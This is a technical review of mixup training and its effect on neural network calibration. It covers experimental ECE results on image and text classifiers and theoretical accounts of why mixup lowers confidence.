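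On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that mixup strengths (α) from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values made the network underfit. With α = 0.2 and 200 epochs (passes through the data), mixup cut the error of a ResNet-50 from 23.6% to 22.1%. On the CIFAR datasets they used α = 1, which turned out to be a poor setting for calibration but cut the error of an 18-layer ResNet from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100.

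### The 2019 calibration study

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, compared standard training, mixup, label smoothing and the confidence penalty, which they call entropy-regularized loss. They trained two older designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained VGG-16 on STL-10, which has larger photographs but only 5,000 labelled training images, and ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing. They trained each network for 200 epochs. A smaller part of the study covered text classifiers and inputs unlike the training data.

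They measured ECE and a second quantity, the overconfidence error. It uses the same bins as ECE but counts only those in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and multiplies each gap by the bin's confidence:

OE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · confₘ · max(confₘ − accₘ, 0)

In the earlier example of 100 predictions, lowering the confidence of the sixty predictions from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves ECE at 8% but reduces the overconfidence error from 5.4% to zero. The overconfidence error therefore distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, but a method can always score well on it by making the network underconfident.

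On these four datasets, all three methods generally reduced ECE compared with standard training, and mixup usually reduced it most. The researchers also tracked confidence and accuracy while training VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. The standard network was underconfident at first but became overconfident because its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off. The mixup network's confidence stayed much closer to its accuracy at the same epochs.

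ECE was lowest for α between 0.2 and 0.4 and got clearly worse above that, while overconfidence error kept falling, so the network must have become underconfident. Thulasidasan and colleagues suggest that this happens because a strongly blended image may resemble a real training image but carry a different label. *Deep Learning with Abstention* (Thulasidasan, 2020), a doctoral thesis that repeats the experiments, attributes it more simply to underfitting, because a large α keeps producing new images that are almost even averages of two others.

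### ResNet-18 on CIFAR

The main experiments stopped at α = 0.5. One referee, whose comments are on NeurIPS's *On Mixup Training* (2019) review page, objected that Zhang's team had used α = 1 and a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets. The paper's appendix has results for that combination, all in percent:

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
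| Standard training | 95.12 | 2.3 | 78.28 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16 | 1.9 | 79.57 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04 | 10 | 79.54 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51 | 8.9 | 79.08 | 6.6 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 (CIFAR-10) or 1 (CIFAR-100) | 95.55 | 4.6 | 78.47 | 60 |

Mixup at the weaker setting has the best accuracy and ECE on both datasets, but its advantage in ECE is only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. The standard networks were already fairly well calibrated, so mixup had little overconfidence to remove.

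On CIFAR-10, raising α from 0.4 to 1 hardly changes accuracy but makes ECE about five times as large. At 96.04% accuracy, overconfidence can account for at most 4 of the 10 points of ECE, so at least 6 must come from underconfidence. The same calculation gives at least 4 points of underconfidence for label smoothing. Thulasidasan's thesis includes no measure of underconfidence because, according to a footnote, deep networks do not seem prone to it. These results are a clear counterexample.

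Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found the same underconfidence in a different network. They searched over α for a Wide ResNet, a shallower ResNet with more channels in each layer, and chose α = 1. On CIFAR-100, the mixup network's accuracy was above its confidence, whereas the network without mixup was overconfident. So researchers who copied α = 1, the usual CIFAR setting in papers on accuracy, could easily end up with an underconfident network.

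The confidence penalty's ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 is puzzling. With ten classes and β = 0.1, the balance point is at 99.96% confidence, so the penalty should have little lasting effect, yet ECE is twice that of standard training. Overconfidence could account for nearly all of the 4.6% only if the network's confidence were close to 100% on every image. Some underconfidence seems more likely, but the study does not report average confidence. Kladny's team later found almost no change from standard training at the same depth and penalty strength, so this single run is weak evidence.

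### Why the penalty's error reached 60%

The ECE of 60% on CIFAR-100 (0.6 in the original table) is about what one would expect from that setting, although it looks like a misprint for 6%. With β = 1 and 100 classes, the balance point limits confidence to about 28%, and the network was right 78.5% of the time. If it had given every test image a confidence of 28%, its ECE would have been about 51%. An ECE of 60% implies an average confidence of roughly 18%, provided that the network was underconfident throughout. That is below the 28% limit, but the limit describes a network that has fully minimized its loss on its training examples, and confidence on new images is usually lower.

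This network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, so choosing β by accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. The main experiments used β = 0.1, ten times weaker, and the paper doesn't explain the change. The 60% is best read as a result about one badly chosen strength, and we can learn very little from it about how the penalty compares with mixup when both are tuned.

### ImageNet

Thulasidasan and colleagues also trained two networks on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, where overfitting should be less of a problem. One was ResNet-50 and the other was ResNeXt-101, a deeper relative that splits each layer into parallel groups. With ResNet-50, mixup did not win. The 2019 paper plots the results as bars, and Wen and colleagues quote the values:

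| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ECE |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 1.8% |
| Confidence penalty | 2.9% |
| Mixup | 3.2% |

With ResNeXt-101, mixup had a lower ECE than the other two. Its accuracy was about 0.4 percentage points higher than theirs on both networks.

A second referee asked why the order changed between the two networks, and the published paper contains no explanation. One possible reason is capacity, since a larger network may have more overconfidence for mixup to remove. In the original ImageNet tests with 90 epochs, mixup improved the accuracy of larger networks by 0.5 to 0.6 points and that of ResNet-50 by only 0.2, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that bigger networks and longer training benefit most. The capacity explanation is still a guess, because the calibration comparison covers only two networks and has no repeated runs.

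The stopping rule also complicates the comparison. Training ended once the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 93% of images. Confidence tends to keep rising late in training, so stopping methods at different times can affect their calibration.

### Blended images with hard labels

Mixup supplies an almost endless variety of new images and also softens their labels. Thulasidasan and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by blending images as usual but giving each blend the one-hot label of its dominant image, so that a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog was labeled "cat".

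This version lost the calibration benefit across six combinations of dataset and network. The researchers conclude that hard labels are one cause of overconfidence and that new images alone do not correct it.

The test is good evidence that mixup needs its soft labels, but using one-hot labels could also create overconfidence of its own. It trains the network to be certain about ambiguous images, such as a blend of 55% cat and 45% dog. The label smoothing results give further support for the role of soft labels, since they show that softer labels can reduce ECE in some settings without any blended images.

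Zhang and colleagues had run a similar test for accuracy on CIFAR-10, with one more variant. The table shows the test errors of an 18-layer ResNet at the better of two weight decay settings and, for the rows with label smoothing, at the best smoothing strength they tried.

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 5.18% |
| Blended images, label of the dominant image | 5.17% |
| Label smoothing | 5.02% |
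| Blended images, smoothed label of the dominant image | 4.98% |
| Mixup | 4.24% |

The fourth row has both new images and soft labels, but the labels are equally soft whatever the blend's λ. It recovers only about a fifth of mixup's accuracy gain, so most of that gain depends on the label matching the image. The 2019 study didn't measure calibration for this variant, so it's unclear whether ECE also depends on the match or just on having softer labels.

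### A thousand epochs

The referee who objected to the choice of α also asked whether mixup networks would become overconfident if trained for long enough. To find out, Thulasidasan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on both CIFAR datasets for 1,000 epochs. The standard network's training loss fell to zero early. The mixup networks' training loss remained substantial to the end, and their ECE showed no upward trend.

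The flat ECE is stronger evidence than the training loss, because mixup's loss can't reach zero even for a perfect network. Its minimum is the average entropy of the blended labels, as in the example of the cat and the dog. At α = 1 with ten equally common classes, this minimum is 0.45, which is the 0.50 from the table above multiplied by 0.9, the fraction of pairs whose classes differ. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) also stresses that a mixup network is near its optimum when its loss approaches this nonzero minimum. As the title says, too much training with mixup may hurt performance on new data, so a stable ECE alone is not a reason to train for 1,000 epochs.

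### Manifold mixup

Blending pixels produces images that don't look like real photographs. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) proposed blending inside the network instead. At each training step, the method picks a layer at random, runs two minibatches up to that layer, and blends the intermediate values and the labels with the same λ. The blended values then pass through the rest of the network, and the resulting loss is used to update every layer, including those before the blend. If the method can only pick the input layer, it is the same as ordinary mixup.

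Verma and colleagues did not report ECE, but they did report cross-entropy on test data:

| | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 cross-entropy | CIFAR-100 test error | CIFAR-100 cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.99% | 0.162 | 21.72% | 1.023 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 2.92% | 0.173 | 18.89% | 0.927 |
| Manifold mixup, α = 2 | 2.55% | 0.111 | 18.04% | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary mixup reduced a Wide ResNet's errors by a quarter but made its cross-entropy worse, as one would expect if α = 1 had made the network underconfident. Manifold mixup improved both measures.

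Thulasidasan and colleagues then measured its ECE, again with accuracy in brackets and all values in percent:

| | Mixup, 200 epochs | Manifold mixup, 200 epochs | Manifold mixup, 2,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.0 (96.16) | 4.7 (95.96) | 7.7 (97.07) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 4.0 (96.42) | 4.0 (96.2) | 0.7 (97.5) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4.7 (79.57) | 22.0 (74.79) | 6.0 (79.73) |
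| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 3.0 (81.22) | 18.7 (77.36) | 3.0 (82.32) |

After 200 epochs, manifold mixup is no better calibrated than ordinary mixup in any row, and on CIFAR-100 it is far worse. Training ten times as long raises accuracy everywhere but has no consistent effect on ECE. On CIFAR-10, the same method has an ECE of 7.7% with one network and 0.7% with a slightly deeper one. The researchers recommend ordinary mixup as the more practical choice, and these results support that recommendation.

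The ordinary mixup result for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 has the same accuracy (79.57%) in this table and the earlier one, but its ECE is 4.7% here and 3.5% there. That gap is almost as large as mixup's advantage over standard training on that dataset, so small differences in ECE may not be reliable.

### How the comparison was set up

For the main results, Thulasidasan and colleagues report each network at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. The first referee worried that this could select networks that were still underfitting or already overfitting. The concern is reasonable, since a standard network goes from underconfident to overconfident during training and its ECE depends on when training stops. The authors' reply, which included the longer training runs, satisfied the referee on most points.

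The main comparison also left out temperature scaling. Thulasidasan and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of training, and they acknowledged that rescaling afterwards generally gives well-calibrated results. Their ECE figures therefore show only which network is best calibrated straight out of training. Someone choosing a method would also need to compare the networks after scaling, because the order could change once each has its own fitted temperature.

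### Later reruns

Newer experiments support the idea that mixup helps when a model is very overconfident. Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used mixup as a baseline for their own method in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*. The table shows ECE, with accuracy in brackets, both in percent. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| | Standard training | Mixup |
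|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 21.6 (70.8) | 4.5 (77.1) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 6.4 (91.3) | 2.6 (94.7) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.4 (60.5) | 3.9 (65.9) |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet | 3.3 (95.1) | 3.8 (94.8) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 2.5 (62.1) | 4.0 (66.6) |

The rows are ordered from the worst-calibrated standard network to the best. Mixup's benefit shrinks down the table, and mixup worsens calibration in the last two rows. The 17-point improvement on CIFAR-100 is much larger than the 1.4 points reported in 2019, but it starts from a much weaker network. The standard Wide ResNet is 70.8% accurate here, while Zhang's team got 80.6% from the same design.

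Ni and colleagues also found that the CIFAR-10 network gradually became underconfident once α rose above 0.1, a lower threshold than the one reported in 2019. A safe value of α evidently does not carry over from one training setup to another. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) describes choosing α as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

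Researchers still use mixup when they have first established that a network is overconfident. *ADC-RANet* (2026) applies it to an image network with several exits, which stops computing as soon as one of its classifiers is confident enough. Overconfidence causes such a network to exit early with wrong answers. The paper measures average confidence minus accuracy at each exit, which, unlike ECE, distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, and finds overconfidence at multiple exits. Mixup suits this case because it adds no computation at prediction time and needs no separate rescaling step.

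## Two mathematical accounts of why mixup lowers confidence

Mixup's soft labels restrain a network only on blended images, yet the experiments show lower confidence on ordinary images too. Two theoretical papers help to explain this. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, rewrite mixup as a form of label smoothing with added noise. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, study a simple classifier whose weights shrink under mixup, and work out when that helps. (Their first author is Linjun Zhang, not the Hongyi Zhang who introduced mixup.)

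### A shrunken example plus noise

The order of the two images in a pair doesn't matter, so we can always list the dominant one first. Its weight λ then lies between 1/2 and 1. Call the average of this weight λ̄, and let x̄ and ȳ be the average image and the average label in the training set. If we fix the first image and average the blend over all possible partners and weights, we get

x̄ + λ̄(xᵢ − x̄)

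The average blend is the original image moved part of the way towards the average image. The label moves in the same way, to ȳ + λ̄(yᵢ − ȳ). Individual blends vary randomly around this average, so mixup is exactly equivalent to training on the shrunken examples with zero-mean random noise added.

In the earlier blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, a pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture became 170. Suppose the average brightness of that pixel over the training set is 120, and α = 1, so that λ̄ = 0.75. The shrunken cat picture has brightness 120 + 0.75 × (200 − 120) = 180 at that pixel, so the noise is 170 − 180 = −10.

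With K equally common classes, the average label gives each class 1/K. The shrunken label is then λ̄yᵢ + (1 − λ̄)/K, which is exactly label smoothing with

ε = 1 − λ̄

The cat's label, with ten classes, becomes 0.775 for cat and 0.025 for everything else. The table converts other mixup strengths.

| α | λ̄ | Equivalent ε | Label of the true class, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
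| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

So α = 0.2 is about as strong as the label smoothing in the 2019 study, and α = 1 is two and a half times as strong. This makes it less surprising that α = 1 so often produced underconfident networks.

Carratino and colleagues also prove that smoothed labels raise the entropy of a linear model's outputs when it is trained with cross-entropy. The average entropy on the training examples is at least λ̄ times what it would be without smoothing, plus (1 − λ̄) times the entropy of ȳ. For ten balanced classes and α = 1, the second term is 0.58, which is about the entropy of an output with 89% on one class and the rest spread evenly over the others.

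On ordinary images, though, mixup lowers confidence less than the smoothed label suggests. If the 2019 study's ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 was underconfident at every confidence level at α = 1, its accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 86%, well above the smoothed label's 77.5%. This is probably because the smoothed label applies to the shrunken image, while an ordinary image lies further from the average and can get a higher confidence. If the logits grew in proportion to that distance, 77.5% confidence on the shrunken image would become 91.5% on the original.

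### Undoing the shrinkage

Mixup trains a network to map shrunken images to shrunken labels, so Carratino and colleagues propose shrinking each test image towards the average image, running the network, and stretching the outputs back by 1/λ̄. With balanced classes, the stretching is temperature scaling with T = λ̄, which makes the outputs more confident. The method needs no held-out data because α already determines λ̄.

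The two steps cancel if the logits are exactly proportional to the distance from the average, but in practice they make a difference. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with α = 0.5, the correction cut ECE from 7.1% to 2.8%. With α = 0.25, where there was less shrinkage to undo, ECE rose from 2.4% to 2.9%. The correction always made standard networks worse, which is good evidence that it compensates for something specific to mixup.

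The correction can worsen calibration on unusual images. On artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, it raised the ECE of the α = 0.5 network from 7.9% to 11.0%. Accuracy on these images was only about 47%, and the network was probably overconfident before the correction.

### What the noise adds

The noise in the image and the noise in the label come from the same partner and the same λ, so they are correlated. If the blended image contains more dog than average, so does its label. To see how this affects training, Carratino and colleagues expand the loss to second order around each shrunken example. The result is the loss on the shrunken examples plus several terms that depend on how the network's output changes with its input.

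With two classes, the main terms raise the loss when the logit changes steeply, with a weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. They lower it when the changes follow the linear trend between images and labels. The terms therefore favor outputs that change gradually from one class to the other, much as mixup's inventors had hoped.

The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.01 at 99%, so the penalty on steepness would almost disappear for a very confident network. Label smoothing prevents this, because with two classes and α = 1 the smoothed label is 0.875, where the weight is still 0.11. This interaction may explain why blending images but keeping hard labels worked poorly in the 2019 experiments.

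A second-order expansion is reliable only for small noise, but mixup can replace up to half of an image. To test the approximation, Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, leaving out one curvature term that made training unstable. The network's loss and accuracy closely followed those from real mixup, and its predictions had similarly low confidence. This result supports the approximation for a small network, but a deep ResNet could behave differently.

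### The two-Gaussian model

The first account explains why confidence falls but not whether the fall is the right size. For that, Zhang, Deng and colleagues use a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x made up of p numbers. The inputs of each class form a round cloud with a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

x | y ~ N(yθ, σ²I)

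The two clouds are centered on θ and −θ, and σ is their spread, which we can set to 1. The classifier doesn't know θ and estimates it from n training examples by averaging:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

It predicts the sign of θ̂·x, and its probability for the class +1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−2θ̂·x))

If θ̂ were exactly θ, this would be the true probability and the classifier would be perfectly calibrated. The mixup version computes the same average over blended inputs and labels. Three theorems compare the two, all of them for large n and with probability close to 1:

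1. **Theorem 3.1.** There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, if p/n lies between them and θ is not too long, some choice of Beta distribution for λ gives ECE(mixup) < ECE(standard).
2. **Theorem 3.2.** There is a threshold that tends to zero as n grows. If p/n is below it, then any fixed Beta distribution gives ECE(standard) < ECE(mixup).
3. **Theorem 3.3.** If p/n settles at a positive constant and θ is long enough, then introducing a slight amount of mixing lowers ECE. The larger p/n is, the faster it falls.

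Mixup therefore helps when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples, and hurts when it is far smaller. The second and third theorems are compatible because one assumes a fixed amount of mixing and the other a vanishingly small amount.

### Why the weights shrink

The contribution of one blended pair to the average is the product of its input and its label:

(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ)(λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ) = λ²xᵢyᵢ + (1 − λ)²xⱼyⱼ + λ(1 − λ)(xᵢyⱼ + xⱼyᵢ)

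Averaged over all pairs, the first two terms give λ² + (1 − λ)² times the standard estimate θ̂. The cross terms give a multiple of x̄ȳ, which is close to zero because the labels +1 and −1 nearly cancel out. Averaging over λ as well, we get

θ̂(mixup) ≈ E[λ² + (1 − λ)²] · θ̂ = (α + 1)/(2α + 1) · θ̂

For α = 1, mixup multiplies every weight by 2/3, which is the same as dividing the logits by 1.5. In this model, mixup therefore acts like temperature scaling with T = 1.5, fixed before seeing the data. At α = 0.2 the temperature is 1.17, and it never exceeds 2, however strong the mixing.

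The decomposition into shrinkage and noise gives the same number. Shrinking both the input and the label by 0.75 multiplies their product by 0.56, and the correlated noise adds back 0.10.

### When shrinking helps

The standard classifier is overconfident because θ̂ contains estimation error. The error in each of its p coordinates has variance 1/n, so the squared length of the error vector is about p/n. Nearly all of this error is perpendicular to θ, so it makes θ̂ longer, and therefore the logits larger, without making the classifier more accurate.

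Because everything is Gaussian, we can calculate exactly how much too big the logits are. The true log-odds of the class +1 (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of −1) equal the classifier's logit multiplied by

r ≈ ‖θ‖² / (‖θ‖² + p/n)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The best temperature is 1/r, or 1 + p/(n‖θ‖²). Mixup with α = 1 is exactly right when r is 2/3, which happens when p/n is half of ‖θ‖².

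Suppose ‖θ‖ = 1 and the standard classifier gives some input a confidence of 90%. Mixup with α = 1 reduces that to 81.2% whatever the amount of data, but the true probability depends on how noisy the estimate is:

| Parameters per 1,000 examples | Best temperature | Standard confidence | Mixup confidence | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 90% | 81.2% | 89.8% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 90% | 81.2% | 88.1% |
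| 500 | 1.5 | 90% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 90% | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| 2,000 | 3 | 90% | 81.2% | 67.5% |

In the first two rows, the standard classifier is nearly calibrated, and mixup makes it underconfident. In the last two, mixup reduces the classifier's overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

Noise in the estimate also causes overconfidence in classifiers that minimize a loss. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove this for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. Even when the data follow a logistic model and there are many more examples than parameters, the fitted classifier is overconfident by an amount roughly proportional to p/n, the ratio of parameters to examples. They add that shrinking the weights generally reduces this error, as long as the weights still point in roughly the right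 direction.

### Networks of different sizes

Zhang, Deng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, with mixup at α = 1. They varied the width from 10 to 3,000 units per layer in networks with eight hidden layers, and separately varied the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. Mixup lowered ECE in the larger networks and could raise it in small ones, which is consistent with the theory. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100.

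Mixup does not always improve the calibration of big networks. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained four ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, each with millions of parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Mixup with α = 1 raised their ECE from 3.3–4.0% to 10.5–12.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the same setting cut ECE from over 20% to 5.0–7.4%.

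One possible reason is that the formula for the best temperature depends on how far apart the classes are as well as on p/n, so a network trained on an easy dataset may need little correction however many parameters it has. With α = 0.1, mixup did improve all four ResNets on CIFAR-10, to between 2.2% and 2.6%.

### How far the result reaches

Theorem 3.1 shows only that a suitable Beta distribution exists. Finding it means matching the shrinkage factor to r, which depends on the unknown length of θ. In practice, one would need held-out data to choose α, and could use the same data to fit a temperature instead. In this model, a fitted temperature calibrates the classifier perfectly at any p/n, because the logits are wrong by a single factor. The theorem compares mixup with an unscaled classifier, and mixup could not beat a well-scaled one here. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023)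 makes the related point that mixup theory in general reveals little about calibration, because a proper analysis would have to include temperature scaling.

A bigger limitation is that the classifier is an average, whereas neural networks are trained by minimizing a loss, which can change mixup's effect. Carratino and colleagues prove, for example, that mixup has no effect on a linear model fitted by least squares. Least squares divides the covariance between inputs and labels by the variance of the inputs. With α = 1, mixup multiplies both by 2/3, and the factor cancels.

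Cross-entropy seems to lie between these two cases, based on a small example in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026). The input is either −1 or 1, and the positive class has a frequency of 25% at −1 and 75% at 1. Standard logistic regression reproduces those frequencies exactly. Mixup with α = 1 adds blended points between the two inputs, and their average labels follow a straight line from 25% to 75%. The standard logistic curve bends away from that line. The paper proves that this curve is no longer optimal under mixup, because a flatter one fits the blended points better.

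If both inputs are equally common, solving numerically for the new slope shows that the confidence falls only from 75% to 74.8%. A temperature of 1.5 would have lowered it to 67.5%. Mixup therefore still lowers the confidence of this loss minimizer, but by far less than the factor of 2/3 implies, so that factor should not be taken as a prediction for real networks.

*On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that mixup should give calibrated outputs only if the classes in the data really are related linearly. An image halfway between a cat and a dog gets a 50/50 label by convention, and training on such labels is not guaranteed to produce the right probabilities for real photographs.

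The theory is more flexible about the shape of the data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the first theorem to inputs produced by applying a nonlinear function to Gaussian ones, as long as the classifier can approximately invert that function. They also extend it to test data whose centers have shifted slightly. In both cases, the final classifier is still a linear average.

### Theory for deep networks

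*Pushing Boundaries* (Fisher, Meng and Papyan, 2024) examines the last layer of a Wide ResNet and a Vision Transformer. In networks trained with mixup, blends of two images from the same class gathered around a single point for that class. Blends of images from two different classes formed channels along the boundary between them, with the most even blends near the middle.

This suggests why confidence might fall on the images that the network is more likely to misclassify. Near the middle of a channel, the network is unsure, and a small disturbance is also more likely to push an image across the boundary. Fisher and colleagues derive a similar arrangement mathematically, but only by treating the last-layer values as free variables, which ignores the rest of the network. The argument also depends on some test images landing where noisy training blends would, and it gives no estimate of how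 far confidence should fall.

In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) give a different theory, for a case in which temperature scaling fails. They consider classes that partly overlap, so that some inputs could belong to either of two classes. A network that fits every training label is confident on these inputs too, and often wrong. With 100 classes, the correct prediction for such an input is 50% for each of two classes, but raising the temperature spreads probability over all 100. Chidambaram and Ge prove that, under certain conditions on the network and data, even the best possible temperature leaves an error that grows with the number of classes.

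A modified form of mixup keeps the error below a constant, but it must blend d + 1 examples at a time, where d is the number of input dimensions. Even for small photographs, that would mean thousands of images per blend. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending pairs is enough for real networks.

To test the theory, they trained a ResNeXt-50 on 4,000 examples from two Gaussian clouds in 300 dimensions. When the clouds were well apart, standard training with temperature scaling had an ECE of 4.1%, compared with 11.6% for mixup without temperature scaling. When the clouds overlapped heavily, the ECE was 40.5% for standard training with temperature scaling and 14.8% for mixup without it.

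The second comparison is not good evidence that mixup beats a properly fitted temperature. After temperature scaling, the standard network had a cross-entropy of 3.73 on the overlapping clouds. A very high temperature would have given each class a probability of 50%, for a cross-entropy of 0.69, so something must have gone wrong when the temperature was fitted. This problem does not affect the proof.

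## Both methods on text classifiers

Mixup averages two inputs, which is easy with photographs because a photograph is a grid of brightness values. A sentence is a sequence of words, and no word lies halfway between "wonderful" and "dull". A computer stores each word as its position in a vocabulary list, so averaging two of these numbers can give an unrelated word. If "wonderful" is entry 6,000 and "dull" is entry 10,000, their average is entry 8,000, which could be "Tuesday". Sentences also differ in length, so their words don't line up the way pixels do.

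The confidence penalty avoids this problem because it depends only on the output probabilities, so it works the same way on text as on images. Researchers had to find a representation inside the network that they could average before they could apply mixup to text.

### What to mix instead of words

The first layer of a text network replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts these numbers, and words with similar uses tend to end up with similar embeddings. Two embeddings can be averaged, even if the result matches no real word.

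Most of the experiments below use BERT or RoBERTa, two closely related language models trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers fine-tune them by training them further on labelled examples of a particular task. Each layer updates every word's vector using the vectors of the other words in the text. The model adds an artificial token, called CLS in BERT (for "classification"), to the start of every input. After the last layer, a small classifier turns the CLS vector, which acts as a summary of the whole text, into logits.

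Zhang and Vaidya (2021), in *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, tested mixing at three places in BERT. The earliest place is the word embeddings, which they blend position by position:

x̃ⁱ = λx₁ⁱ + (1 − λ)x₂ⁱ

Here x₁ⁱ is the embedding at position i of the first sentence. Mixing "the film was wonderful" with "a very dull plot" blends "the" with "a", "film" with "very", and so on. If one sentence is shorter, filler tokens make up the difference. In a test with 64 training sentences, accuracy was 80–82% when the shorter sentence of each pair was padded to match the longer one, but only 68–74% when every sentence was padded to the longest length in the dataset.

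The latest point at which mixup can blend two texts is the CLS vector. If f(x) is the vector for text x, the blend is λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂), so the texts don't need to match in length or word order. Manifold mixup instead mixes at a randomly chosen layer. Wherever the mixing happens, the labels are mixed with the same λ.

Mixing the CLS vector limits confidence on ordinary sentences more directly than mixing inputs does. The classifier that reads this vector is usually a single linear layer, so the logits of a blend are the same blend of the two texts' logits. Very large logits on the originals would therefore make it too confident on most blends, whereas a network that mixes inputs could in principle predict 70/30 on a blend and still be 100% confident on both originals. For two equally common classes and α = 1, the loss is lowest when confidence on unmixed training examples is about 97%.

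### Mixup on film reviews, news and grammar

As part of a 2019 study, Thulasidasan and colleagues ran the first test of how mixup affects the calibration of text classifiers. They mixed word embeddings in a small convolutional network, whose filters slide along the sentence. They started with embeddings from GloVe, a published set of word vectors, and updated them during training. They used two collections of film reviews (MR and IMDb) and TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer expected. Mixup reduced ECE and overconfidence on all three datasets. The researchers deliberately chose an older design, so the result doesn't show whether mixup would help BERT.

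Zhang and Vaidya tested mixup on text classifiers with five runs per setting and α = 1 on most tasks. AG News contains news articles on four topics. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical, RTE asks whether one statement follows from another, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table shows ECE in percent.

| Task and number of training examples | No mixup | CLS vector | Word embeddings | Random layer |
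|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 25,000 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| IMDb, 32 | 29.0 | 21.0 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| AG News, 120,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| AG News, 32 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| CoLA, 8,551 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| RTE, 2,491 | 27.6 | 20.8 | – | – |
| BoolQ, 9,427 | 24.8 | 21.8 | – | – |

Mixup lowered ECE in every test. Zhang and Vaidya summarize the reduction as up to 50%, which roughly matches the results for the random-layer version on full datasets. With 32 film reviews, ECE fell by 88% and accuracy rose from 68.2% to 72.3%.

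Blending word by word can hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar, since it can mix a noun with a verb. On CoLA, the score (a correlation between predictions and labels, times 100) fell from 52.5 to 50.8 with mixed embeddings and to 51.0 with random layers, but was 52.8 with CLS mixing. The standard errors are between 0.6 and 1.0, so the drop is not certain. ECE still improved on CoLA.

On BoolQ, CLS mixing removed only 3 of the 25 points of ECE. This may be because the 97% limit on confidence is far above the network's accuracy of 73%. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence with mixup was still about 95%.

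### When mixup made BERT worse

Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, got the opposite result with larger tasks and α = 0.4. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing, and SWAG asks for the most plausible continuation of a sentence. The figures are ECE in percent, averaged over five runs:

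| | SNLI | QQP | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| BERT, label smoothing | 7.1 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| BERT, mixup on word embeddings | 7.7 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| BERT, guided mixup | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa, label smoothing | 6.4 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| RoBERTa, mixup on word embeddings | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| RoBERTa, guided mixup | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

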